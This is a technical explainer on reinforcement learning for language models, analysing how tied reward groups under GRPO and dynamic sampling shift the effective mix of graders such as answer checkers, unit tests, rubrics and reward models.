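# How zero-variance groups and difficulty filtering change the mix of graders in reinforcement learning

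## What is a grader mix, and why do equal scores teach nothing?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from scores on its own answers. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. At each step, a program called the trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks or requests for advice. The model writes one or more answers to each prompt. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so two answers to the same prompt usually differ. A grader gives each answer a number, called the reward. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. The updated model writes the answers for the next step, and training often continues for hundreds of steps.

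*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the training goal as maximizing the average of r(x, y), the reward for answer y to prompt x, with prompts drawn from the dataset and answers drawn from the model. Each grader counts in that average in proportion to its share of the prompts. In group-relative methods such as GRPO, which compare several answers to one prompt, a grader's contribution to the parameter updates can differ from that share.

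### Graders and the nominal mix

A grader can be a program, a test suite, a rubric, a reward model or another language model. Graders that score in the same way form a grader type.

*Exact-answer checkers* compare the model's final answer with a stored one. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), answers to HotPotQA, a set of factual questions that each draw on several documents, must match the stored text exactly. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a program checks whether the two answers are mathematically equivalent. *Test suites* run code that the model wrote. In the same paper, a solution to MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, is correct only if it passes every test. *Constraint checkers* check the form of a text. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracts 8,887 such constraints from about 5,000 prompts.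 The most common ones require the answer to contain a given phrase, have a given number of paragraphs or begin with given words.

Other graders use a model to assess the answer. A *model judge* is a language model that receives the question and the candidate answer, often with a reference answer, and returns a verdict. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge answers to TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, with a YES or NO. A *rubric* splits the judgement into criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the reference judge marks answers to HealthBench's health questions on one criterion per call, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. A *reward model* is a network that outputs a number for overall quality. It suits prompts with no single right answer, such as the chat prompts on travel, education or business in *Where and What to Reward?*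 (2026).

Each prompt comes with its grader. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses the word "environment" for a dataset together with its reward function. The nominal mix is the share of each grader type among the prompts in the dataset, or in the sampling weights that the developers configured. Published mixes, however, usually go by domain. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model from JetBrains, gives this one for the model's Instruct version:

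| Domain | Prompts | Share | Scoring, where the report describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 57,500 | 22% | Test suites; for JetBrains' own tasks, the fraction of tests passed |
| Mathematics | 60,000 | 23% | Strict match with a reference answer for problems without tools |
| Agentic tool use | 36,000 | 14% | For workplace tasks, comparison with a correct end state |
| Instruction following | 49,500 | 19% | Constraint checks; validation of structured output |
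| Reasoning | 35,000 | 13% | A separate checker for each of about a hundred puzzle types |
| Knowledge | 22,500 | 9% | Multiple-choice questions |

Readers can only roughly infer the mix of grader types from such a table. One dataset in the Mellum 2 mix pairs hard mathematics problems with a Python tool. The developers describe it under code and also count it under mathematics, though the model's final output is an answer, not a program. They write that every prompt admits a programmatic check, yet their list of grading services for the run includes a model judge for free-form outputs, which has no line in the table. Prompts in the same domain can also have different graders. Of the 5,000 chat prompts in *Where and What to Reward?*, 4.4% concern mathematics or statistics. A count by domain would group them with the mathematics problems, although a reward model scores them instead of an answer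 checker. Some prompts have several graders. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* uses programs to check explicit constraints, and rubrics and an overall reward to score quality.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a method that DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model in 2024. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good an answer the model should be expected to give. GRPO does without that network. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, and the group's own average serves as the standard of comparison. The advantage of answer i is

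Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The trainer multiplies the update for every token of answer i by the advantage Aᵢ. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage further from zero has a stronger effect.

Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive advantages cancel the six negative ones, so the total is zero, as it is in every group.

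Implementations differ in detail. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, which gives about +1.62 and −0.54 for the same group. Mellum 2's developers don't divide by the standard deviation, and they subtract the mean of the *other* answers' rewards from each reward, which gives about +0.86 and −0.29.

If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every numerator is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong and the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantage to zero. Other implementations add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the advantage is then exactly zero too. *ExTra* (2026) shows that when every advantage is zero, the reward part of the GRPO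 objective does not depend on the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero. The proof holds for any common reward c, so this gradient is also zero when eight programs each pass six of ten tests.

Such a group is called a zero-variance group, or a tie. All eight correct answers earned the full reward, but GRPO compares each reward only with those of the other seven answers, not with a fixed standard. A derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* shows this by adding artificial answers with reward 0 to a group of correct ones. Adding one to a group of eight correct answers gives each of the eight an advantage of about +0.33, though the answers themselves have not changed.

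*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves, for rewards of +1 and −1 and an objective without other terms, that the gradient from one prompt can be no larger than a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, that standard deviation is 1 with four correct answers, 0.87 with two, 0.66 with one and 0 with none. One lucky success therefore raises the limit on a prompt's gradient from zero to about two thirds of its maximum. The actual gradient may be smaller, since it also depends on how the answers differ. Liu and colleagues define a metric for the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary within the group. When computed separately for one task or grader type, that fraction is its retention rate.

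### What a tied group can still do

A tied group gives no reward gradient, but many versions of GRPO optimise more than reward. A KL penalty penalises the model for moving its word probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. An entropy bonus favours spread-out probabilities, so that the model keeps trying different answers. In the usual formula, neither term depends on the advantage, so both can still affect training on a tied group.

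*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers drew 512 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and kept 190 problems on which the answers were all right or all wrong. They compared GRPO training on this set, which they named Zero-Variance MATH, with training on ordinary MATH, using groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001 by default. They tracked the distance from the reference model, the average advantage and the accuracy. On the zero-variance problems, the advantage signal vanished and, by their account, the KL term came to dominate the update. They concluded that such problems mainly restrain the model from moving and do little to improve it.

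The result agrees with the algebra, but it doesn't directly show that the KL penalty dominates, because the researchers did not track the size of each term's gradient. The average advantage is a coarse measure, because advantages sum to zero in every group, tied or not. The KL penalty is at its minimum when the model equals the reference, so it can't pull the model back until something else has moved it. It dominates here mostly because it is the only term left. The ties are also not quite certain. After 512 failures in a row, a true pass rate of 0.6% is still compatible with the data at the usual 95% level, and at that rate about one in twenty groups of eight answers would contain a success.

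An ordinary batch contains both tied groups and groups whose scores differ, and the KL and entropy terms act on all of them. He et al. point out that zero-advantage groups raise the relative weight of these terms, which can make training less stable. If 60 of 100 groups tie, the reward gradient comes from only 40 groups while the other terms act on all 100, so their weight relative to reward is 2.5 times what it would be in a batch without ties. He et al. therefore admit only groups with non-zero advantages to the batch.

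Removing tied groups does not cure every such instability. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, each of which it solved in at most one of sixteen attempts. The KL and entropy terms destabilised training even when the researchers excluded zero-variance groups from those terms as well. The exclusion reduced the instability, but the researchers had to drop both terms to eliminate it, which also gave a higher reward. On easier problems, both terms helped. Mellum 2's developers use no KL penalty and report that recent large open systems have converged on leaving it out. In a recipe with neither term, a tied group contributes nothing to the gradient.

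However, answers that get the same verdict from the grader can still get different rewards. The Mellum 2 recipe lowers the reward of a correct answer if it contains many phrases like "wait, let me think" or approaches the length limit, so eight correct answers can end up with different rewards. *ARES* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that merges the KL penalty into the reward, which can also separate the rewards of equally graded answers. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies even small differences. If seven correct answers keep a reward of 1 and a penalty cuts the eighth to 0.9, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, exactly as if the eighth answer had been wrong. Mellum 2's version without the division keeps the difference at its original scale. In such a group, the model learns about style or length, and the correctness checker contributes nothing to the update.

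### The question for a mixed dataset

Most of these experiments used math problems and final-answer checkers. It is safe to infer from the formula that equal rewards from rubrics, reward models and model judges also make the reward gradient vanish, because the formula doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. But the formula can't tell us how often each type of grader produces equal rewards, which depends on the grader, the task and the model's current skill.

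If some graders' groups tie more often than others', the composition of the dataset does not show which graders are influencing the model. When every group scored by answer checkers ties at a given step, the whole reward gradient comes from the other graders, even if answer checkers score most of the dataset. Many trainers, including Mellum 2's, also discard tied groups and fill the batch with groups that did not tie, which is called dynamic sampling. The effective mix is each grader type's share of what updates the model, and it can change from step to step while the dataset's nominal mix stays fixed.

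The difference matters for any claim about what a training run rewards. Mellum 2's developers, for example, prefer programmatic checks partly because the noise of a trained reward model could dominate the gradient. In a run that uses both kinds of grader, keeping the share of reward-model prompts in the dataset small does not prevent this, because the noise enters through the groups whose scores differ.

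## How do dropped groups change each grader's share?

A grader that returns only right or wrong ties a group when all G answers pass or all G fail. The model draws its answers independently. If each answer is correct with probability p, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The rest is the retention rate:

a(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate p | Retention, G = 8 | Retention, G = 16 |
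|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 94% | 99.7% |
| 0.50 | 99.2% | 99.997% |

A task that the model solves 95% of the time keeps as few groups as one that it solves 5% of the time. Retention changes little for pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8 and falls quickly outside that range. When the pass rate is near 0 or 1, retention a(p) is close to G times the probability of the rarer outcome. Moving from eight answers per group to sixteen then keeps almost twice as many groups but requires twice as many answers.

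The curve a(p) is concave because its second derivative, −G(G − 1)[p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)], is negative everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, the mean retention of a set of prompts cannot exceed the retention at their mean pass rate. Suppose the model solves half of a task's prompts 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. With groups of eight, retention at the mean pass rate of 0.5 would be 99%, but the task's actual retention is only 34%.

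Real datasets have this kind of spread in pass rates. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. Each problem comes with the fraction of 64 attempts that the model Llama-3.1-8B got right. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight and 32% of groups of sixteen would tie. If every problem had the same pass rate, that rate would have to be about 0.10 or 0.90 for 44% of groups of eight to tie. Drawing groups of eight directly from the stored attempts gave 43%, close to the calculated 44%. Llama never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and Bay and Yearick treat these 11.2% as tied at any group size. This slightly overstates the ties, since 64 failures in a row don't rule out a pass rate of a few per cent.

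If a grader has more than two possible scores and gives a prompt's answers score v with probability q_v, retention is 1 minus the sum of q_v^G over all scores. Because of the exponent, only a very common score lowers retention much. If a judge gives 60% of a prompt's answers the same score, fewer than 2% of its groups of eight will have identical scores throughout.

### Shares in a three-grader example

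Let w be a grader type's nominal share of the prompts and ā the mean retention of its groups. Its effective share, measured in retained groups, is

effective share = w × ā / (sum of w × ā over all grader types).

Suppose a dataset has 50% mathematics problems scored by exact-answer checkers, 30% programming tasks scored by unit tests and 20% writing tasks scored by a model judge, with groups of eight. We assume the judge's retention stays at 0.98. Early in training, the model solves the mathematics problems 50% of the time and the programming tasks 20% of the time. Later, these rates rise to 95% and 50%.

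| | Maths, answer checker | Code, unit tests | Writing, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal share | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Early: retention | 0.992 | 0.832 | 0.98 |
| Early: effective share | 52.7% | 26.5% | 20.8% |
| Later: retention | 0.337 | 0.992 | 0.98 |
| Later: effective share | 25.4% | 45.0% | 29.6% |

Early in training, the effective mix is close to the nominal one. Later, the answer checker's share has halved because the model has become good at mathematics. The judge's share has risen by almost nine percentage points, even though the judge, its prompts and the spread of its scores are unchanged. The pass rates are invented, so the sizes of these shifts are only illustrative, but any right-or-wrong grader loses share this way when its tasks approach saturation and the other graders' tasks do not.

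Larger groups reduce the shift. With sixteen answers per prompt, the later shares would be about 36%, 38% and 26%. Variation in pass rates within a task increases the shift. If the model solved half the mathematics problems every time and the other half 90% of the time, the average would still be 0.95, but mean retention would fall to 0.285 and the answer checker's share to 22%. An accuracy curve for each task is therefore not enough to calculate the effective mix.

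### Dropping groups and refilling the batch

Dynamic sampling comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *DAPO*, a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and keeps a copy of the current model.
2. The copy writes G answers to each prompt, and the grader scores them.
3. The trainer discards every group in which all or none of the answers are correct, and puts the remaining groups in a buffer.
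4. If the buffer is not yet full, the trainer goes back to the first step and draws more prompts, without having updated the model.
5. Once the buffer is full, the trainer computes the advantages and updates the model.

DAPO's main run used batches of 512 prompts with sixteen answers each, and the trainer made sixteen updates per round. Its filter is based on correctness, not the final reward. DAPO also has a length penalty, which can give correct answers different rewards, as in Mellum 2's recipe, but the trainer still discards a group in which all answers are correct. Every group used for training therefore has some answers the checker marked correct and some it marked incorrect. Rubrics and reward models don't mark answers as correct or incorrect, so a trainer that uses them must compare the rewards themselves.

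For a given model, dynamic sampling does not change the expected shares. In plain GRPO, a batch of B prompts contains on average B × w × ā untied groups of each type. Dynamic sampling draws from the same prompts and applies the same test, so the probability that a retained group belongs to a given type is that type's effective share. The shares could differ if the trainer filled the buffer with whichever groups finished first, because tasks with short answers would then take up more of it.

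The number of groups does change. For the three-grader example with a batch of 512, the expected counts per round, rounded to whole groups, are:

| | Maths | Code | Writing | Prompts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, plain GRPO | 254 | 128 | 100 | 512 |
| Early, refilled | 270 | 136 | 107 | 544 |
| Later, plain GRPO | 86 | 152 | 100 | 512 |
| Later, refilled | 130 | 230 | 152 | 773 |

In plain GRPO, the judge scores about 100 useful groups per round both early and late, so its share grows only because the number of useful mathematics groups falls. With refilling, the number of useful groups the judge scores rises from 107 to 152. The trainer replaces the missing mathematics groups with groups whose scores are not all tied, mostly from code and writing.

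In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) drop tied groups from the loss without replacing them and average over the rest. They contrast this method, part of their ScaleRL recipe, with DAPO's resampling. The counts are the same as in plain GRPO, but the average no longer includes zeros. In the later state of the example, 66% of the groups remain, so the average reward gradient is about 1.5 times as large. This factor is the same for every grader type, so again the shares don't change.

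The optimiser can reduce the difference between these options. AdamW, which DAPO uses, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, which largely cancels any uniform rescaling of the gradients. A judge that keeps supplying 100 groups while the others supply fewer can therefore gain influence over each step even if the dropped groups aren't replaced.

### Weighting groups by their advantages

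Counting retained groups gives an evenly split group the same weight as a group with a single correct answer, although GRPO learns more from the even split. The mean absolute advantage of a group captures part of this difference. Let p̂ be the fraction of a group's answers that are correct, which varies from group to group around the true pass rate p. Each correct answer lies 1 − p̂ above the mean reward, and each wrong answer lies p̂ below it. The mean distance from the mean reward is p̂(1 − p̂) + (1 − p̂)p̂, or 2p̂(1 − p̂). The standard deviation σ of the rewards is √(p̂(1 − p̂)), so dividing by it gives a mean absolute advantage of 2√(p̂(1 − p̂)). A group's weight is therefore 2σ with the division and 2σ² without it.

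If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a group of eight answers with four correct has 2.3 times the weight of a group with one correct. Dividing reduces that ratio to 1.5.

Bay and Yearick prove a closely related result about the update itself, which they name the group-standard-deviation identity. For each answer there is a direction in which changing the parameters makes that answer more probable. Let s₊ be the average of these directions over the correct answers and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. GRPO multiplies each answer's direction by its advantage and takes the mean over the group. The correct answers make up a fraction p̂ of the group and have an advantage of (1 − p̂)/σ each, so s₊ enters with weight p̂(1 − p̂)/σ. Since p̂(1 − p̂) is σ², the weight is σ. The same calculation for the wrong answers gives −σ. The update from one prompt is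 therefore

σ × (s₊ − s₋).

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group counts. If the trainer doesn't divide, the factor is σ² instead. Dr. GRPO uses this method, and so do Mellum 2's developers, up to a constant. DAPO divides by σ and then discards groups in which σ is zero, a step called dynamic sampling that changes how many groups the trainer collects. The discarded groups already had a factor of zero, so for any single retained group, DAPO's advantage calculation gives the same update as GRPO's.

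Bay and Yearick's claim that σ is exactly the size of the update holds only in their simplified model with a single parameter per prompt, where s₊ − s₋ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of s₊ − s₋ depends on how much the right and wrong answers differ, which can also make gradients differ in size between tasks. The identity also covers only right-or-wrong rewards and leaves out the KL penalty and clipping, which limits how far one update can change a word's probability.

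For the answer checker and the unit tests in the example, the expected weights follow from averaging 2σ or 2σ² over all possible numbers of correct answers. The judge needs further assumptions. With the division, assume a mean absolute advantage of 0.75 in its retained groups. The value cannot exceed 1, whatever the scores look like. Without the division, assume that its scores lie on average half a point from the group's mean on a ten-point scale. The later shares then depend on the measure:

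| Measure, later in training | Maths | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained groups | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Advantages, divided by σ | 22% | 51% | 27% |
| Advantages, undivided, judge's scores rescaled to 0–1 | 23% | 72% | 5% |
| Advantages, undivided, judge's scores left at 0–10 | 15% | 48% | 36% |

Mathematics' share is 56% as large as code's by group count, 42% by advantages divided by σ and 32% by undivided advantages. Counting groups therefore understates how much a nearly saturated task loses, because most of its surviving groups have only one wrong answer. The judge's share depends on the scale of its scores unless advantages are divided by σ. In the last two rows, changing the scale moves the judge's undivided share from 5% to 36%.

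ScaleRL instead divides all advantages by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch. This scales every grader's advantages by the same factor, so their relative weights are the same as without division. Khatri and colleagues found that this performed similarly to dividing by each group's own standard deviation and to not dividing at all. However, they compared the methods on mathematics problems with one type of grader, so differences in reward scale between graders could not affect the result. The choice should matter more in a run that mixes graders, but this is an inference from the formulas.

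The division also shifts weight within a single task. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, when groups are very large, it raises the gradient share of problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because so many groups at these extremes tie.

### Does dynamic sampling improve results?

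Researchers disagree about whether refilling the batch is worth generating the extra answers. Their experiments used mathematics or arithmetic tasks with verifiable answers, so they measure how well a model learns one kind of task. None of them tests what happens when dropped groups are replaced by groups from another grader.

Yu and colleagues report the largest gain. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaging over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Adding their other techniques one at a time raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50%. In a separate comparison on a baseline setting, the model reached the same performance in fewer steps with dynamic sampling. They also report that total training time hardly increased, because a few very long answers already take up most of the generation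 time. The share of prompts with only correct answers grew during training, and refilling the batch should help most when that share is high.

The eight-point gain is still weak evidence for the size of the effect. The test added techniques one at a time, and this one came last, so its gain depends on all the others already being in place. The gain could have been larger or smaller if the techniques had been added in a different order.

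Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no gain from dynamic sampling. He trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with groups of eight, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number through a series of arithmetic steps. Dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not the accuracy. After a peak around step 75, the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it, and each step took over 25% longer. Lian concludes that DAPO works best with dynamic sampling switched off. This conclusion rests on the curves from the Countdown runs, because his table of general benchmark scores includes DAPO only without dynamic sampling.

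Lian's explanation is also doubtful. He argues that dynamic sampling can remove the correct answers to a prompt, leaving the model to learn from worse ones. But DAPO's algorithm keeps or discards whole groups, and a discarded group of all-correct answers would have contributed no reward gradient. Either his implementation differs from the published algorithm, or the accuracy fell for another reason.

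The two results are easier to compare per generated answer than per step. In the later state of the three-grader example, 773 prompts yield about 512 useful groups with either method. Dynamic sampling uses them all in one round, while plain GRPO spreads them over one and a half. Refilling therefore works like a batch size that grows as more groups tie. Each step has a less noisy gradient, but the model takes fewer steps for the same number of answers. Dynamic sampling looks better when results are plotted by step, because each of its steps uses more answers. This makes Lian's null result stronger evidence against a benefit, at least for a small model on an easy puzzle. It also means that the saving in steps that Yu and colleagues report comes partly from using more answers per step. Their claim about total time is more relevant, and it depends on how much spare capacity the hardware has while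 it waits for the longest answers.

Some of the benefit may not require refilling. Khatri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics and fitted curves to its pass rate on held-out problems. The pass rate levelled off higher when they left tied groups out of the loss, without replacing them, than when they included them. When they later removed one component at a time from the finished ScaleRL recipe, most variants levelled off at similar pass rates and differed mainly in how much computing they needed to reach them. Bay and Yearick's simulation gives clearer support for DAPO. With groups of eight, DAPO improved the hardest quarter of the prompts faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, but it had to sample 3.5 times as many groups. However, the 6,000 simulated prompts are independent coin flips with adjustable odds, so learning one can't help or harm another, whereas in a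 language model it can.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, accept that dynamic sampling stabilises training but argue that it wastes rare successes. They prove that on hard prompts it raises the average absolute advantage of wrong answers more than that of correct ones. At a pass rate of 0.1 with groups of eight, the average is multiplied by 1.92 for wrong answers and 1.00 for correct ones. The theorem is right, but it doesn't show that rare successes are wasted. The average for wrong answers rises because the trainer has removed groups in which every answer was wrong and had an advantage of zero. In the remaining groups, every advantage is unchanged, and the positive and negative ones still sum to zero.

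Their remedy, which doubles the advantages of correct answers in groups where fewer than half are correct, still improved results. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the average score rose from 34.55% with DAPO to 39.63% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 41.49% to 46.89% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Plain GRPO scored 33.68% and 37.74%, but the gap between GRPO and DAPO reflects all of DAPO's changes, not dynamic sampling alone. In a mixed dataset, the remedy would also shift the effective mix toward graders of hard tasks. Correct answers account for half of a group's total absolute advantage, so doubling their advantages gives a low-scoring group 1.5 times its former weight.

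Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, object that dynamic sampling wastes compute by discarding answers the model has already written. In their method, the model writes one answer per prompt, and the trainer compares that answer's reward with a running estimate of the prompt's pass rate, so there are no groups that could tie. They also sample prompts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)) + 0.05, where p is the estimated pass rate, which favors prompts with p near 0.5. With Qwen3-8B, the method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points across five hard mathematics benchmarks.

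Training without groups still shifts weight between graders. If the running estimates of pass rates are accurate, the group-free trainer draws a prompt with a pass rate of 0.95 about half as often as one at 0.5, and the prompt's mean absolute advantage is about a fifth as large. It therefore gets roughly a tenth of the weight of the prompt at 0.5, compared with about a quarter under GRPO with groups of eight and division by σ. A nearly saturated grader would lose more of its share under the group-free method than under GRPO, even though the group-free method uses every answer.

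## Which graders give equal scores, and which rarely do?

The three-grader example assumed that a model judge keeps 98% of its groups while an answer checker keeps only 34%. Whether real graders differ that much depends on which scores they can give and how often a model's answers get the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, gives the common advice that developers should use a reward with a range, or an algorithm that filters out groups with equal scores, because a pass/fail reward pushes groups toward equal scores. A range helps less than that advice suggests, because many graded scores have a maximum and good answers tie at it.

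### Scores with a maximum

An all-or-nothing test suite or rubric produces tied groups in the same way as an answer checker, but answers pass it less often because one failed test or criterion fails the whole answer. Suppose an answer must meet twelve independent criteria and has an 80% chance of meeting each one. It has only a 7% chance of meeting all twelve, so 57% of groups of eight answers tie, nearly all of them at zero. A grader that counted the criteria met would almost never give all eight answers the same score.

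*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that a pass/fail version of the rubric reward gave only 21 of 6,000 answers a non-zero score. Even an answer with a normalised rubric score of 0.92 got zero. The groups had six answers each, so at most 21 of about 1,000 groups can have contained a success, and at least 97.9% must have tied. Two graded versions of the reward gave 62.2% of answers a non-zero score, but the share of groups retained may differ, because between 0.3% and 38% of groups could still have tied at zero, depending on how the zeros clustered.

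Partial credit separates answers that fail to different degrees. It does nothing for eight answers that all earn full marks, which tie under a fractional score exactly as they do under a pass/fail one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, measured this on search agents, which are models that look up evidence on the web before answering a question. Their base reward is the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference, a fraction between 0 and 1, with a reward of −1 for a badly formatted answer. They report how groups tied during training:

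| Model | All fully correct | All wrong | Same partial score | Total tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 14.3% | 2.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.1% | 14.3% | 3.5% | 48.0% |

The word-overlap grader can give many different scores, but over 40% of groups tied, almost always at the lowest or highest score. The answers to these questions are often a name or a date, which usually matches completely or not at all. I infer from this result, without a direct measurement, that the fraction of unit tests passed probably behaves similarly, since a program that crashes fails every test and a correct one passes them all.

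Rubrics with many items produce fewer ties. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and added up the points for the criteria met. In groups of eight answers, 5.8% of answer pairs on medical questions and 20.6% on science questions had equal totals. If all eight totals in a group are equal, all 28 of its pairs are tied, so the share of tied groups cannot exceed the share of tied pairs. Retention was therefore at least 94% on the medical questions and 79% on the science questions, and possibly much higher.

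These rubrics separate answers less finely than their length suggests. Across the datasets and models tested, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group. In a rubric of twelve criteria, that would leave about two to six that distinguish the answers. When only one criterion varies, the rubric acts as a pass/fail checker for that criterion. Inconsistent judging makes equal scores less common. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each criterion, 1.27% of the verdicts differed from the consensus. With twelve criteria and eight answers, that is about one inconsistent verdict per group, which can be enough to break a tie between equally good answers.

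Some ties arise only because different sets of criteria add up to the same total. Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a statistical estimate of quality that accounts for each criterion's difficulty, as some school exams do. This reduced tied pairs by 2% to 58%, depending on the dataset and the model. With one training run per condition, the average share of criteria met rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B but changed by no more than 0.2 points for two other models. The method also reweights untied answers, so the gain for Qwen3.5-4B may not come from breaking ties.

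A judge that gives whole-number scores, say from 1 to 10, loses many groups to ties only if it gives most of a prompt's answers the same score. If it gives 90% of them a 9, about 43% of its groups of eight tie, roughly the same as for a pass/fail checker at a pass rate of 0.90. The retention of 0.98 assumed in the three-grader example is therefore plausible for a judge that spreads its scores, but far too high for one that gives nearly every answer the same score. This conclusion is based on arithmetic because few tie rates have been published for this type of grader.

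### Scores that compare answers or have no maximum

A reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so two different answers almost never get the same score. A group ties only if the model being trained writes the same text eight times or if the trainer rounds or caps the scores. Because this follows from the form of the output, it should hold however good the model being trained becomes. Unlike a problem graded by an answer checker, one graded by a reward model therefore stays in training even when every answer is correct, because some correct answers still score slightly higher than others.

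Pairwise comparison also keeps solved prompts in training, because one good answer can still be better than another. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. For each prompt, the trainer picks one of the model's sixteen answers at random as a reference. A judge model compares every answer with the reference and gives both a score between 0 and 10. An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other answer gets −1. The trainer does not subtract the group's mean or divide by its standard deviation.

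Without the subtraction, equal scores no longer cancel. If the reference is the best of the sixteen, every answer gets −1, and the update lowers the probability of all of them, including the best. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a prompt if the sum of its sixteen scores is too far from zero, which in their setting happens when fewer than four or more than twelve answers beat the reference.

The share of prompts this rule discards hardly depends on the model's skill. If the judge ranks the sixteen answers consistently and without ties, the number that beat a random reference is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15. Nine of these sixteen outcomes pass the test, so retention is 56% for both weak and strong writers. In a mixed dataset, such a grader would start with a smaller share of the retained prompts than of the dataset, then gain share as the pass/fail graders approached saturation.

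Pairwise judges can also produce ties. ARBOR adds a reward for how well the agent searched to one based on word overlap. A judge compares pairs of attempts on two criteria at a time, with 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and each attempt gets the average of its comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three average 0.5. With the search reward added, 23% to 33% of groups still tied, compared with 41% to 48% under word overlap alone. Some of the remaining ties come from the design, because the trainer discards a criterion's scores when they vary too little and uses no criteria until it has built up a stock of them.

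### Small differences at full size

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these slight differences, just as it magnifies a small length penalty. Suppose eight answers to a mathematics problem are all correct, and a reward model gives four of them 2.31 and four 2.30. Each score is 0.005 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Four right and four wrong answers graded by an answer checker would have the same advantages, so a 0.01-point difference in style affects training as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

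The small constant that many implementations add to the denominator does not prevent this. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project on medical dialogue, sets the constant to 0.000001, which would shrink the advantages in the example above by one part in five thousand.

Whether such an update is useful depends on what caused the small difference in scores. A reward model may score one proof above another because it is clearer, or just because it is longer. The division has the same effect in both cases. Without the division, a near-tie barely changes the model being trained, though the group still counts in full toward any tally of retained groups.

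### What the filter tests

With pass/fail rewards and no other terms, there is only one sensible filter, since correctness and reward vary in the same groups. With any other reward, developers must choose what has to vary. The table applies three possible tests to invented groups of eight, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer:

| Group | Correctness varies | Total reward varies | Standard deviation above 0.05 |
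|---|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | keep | keep | keep |
| All right, one loses 0.1 for length | drop | keep | drop |
| All right, a judge's bonus differs by 0.01 | drop | keep | drop |
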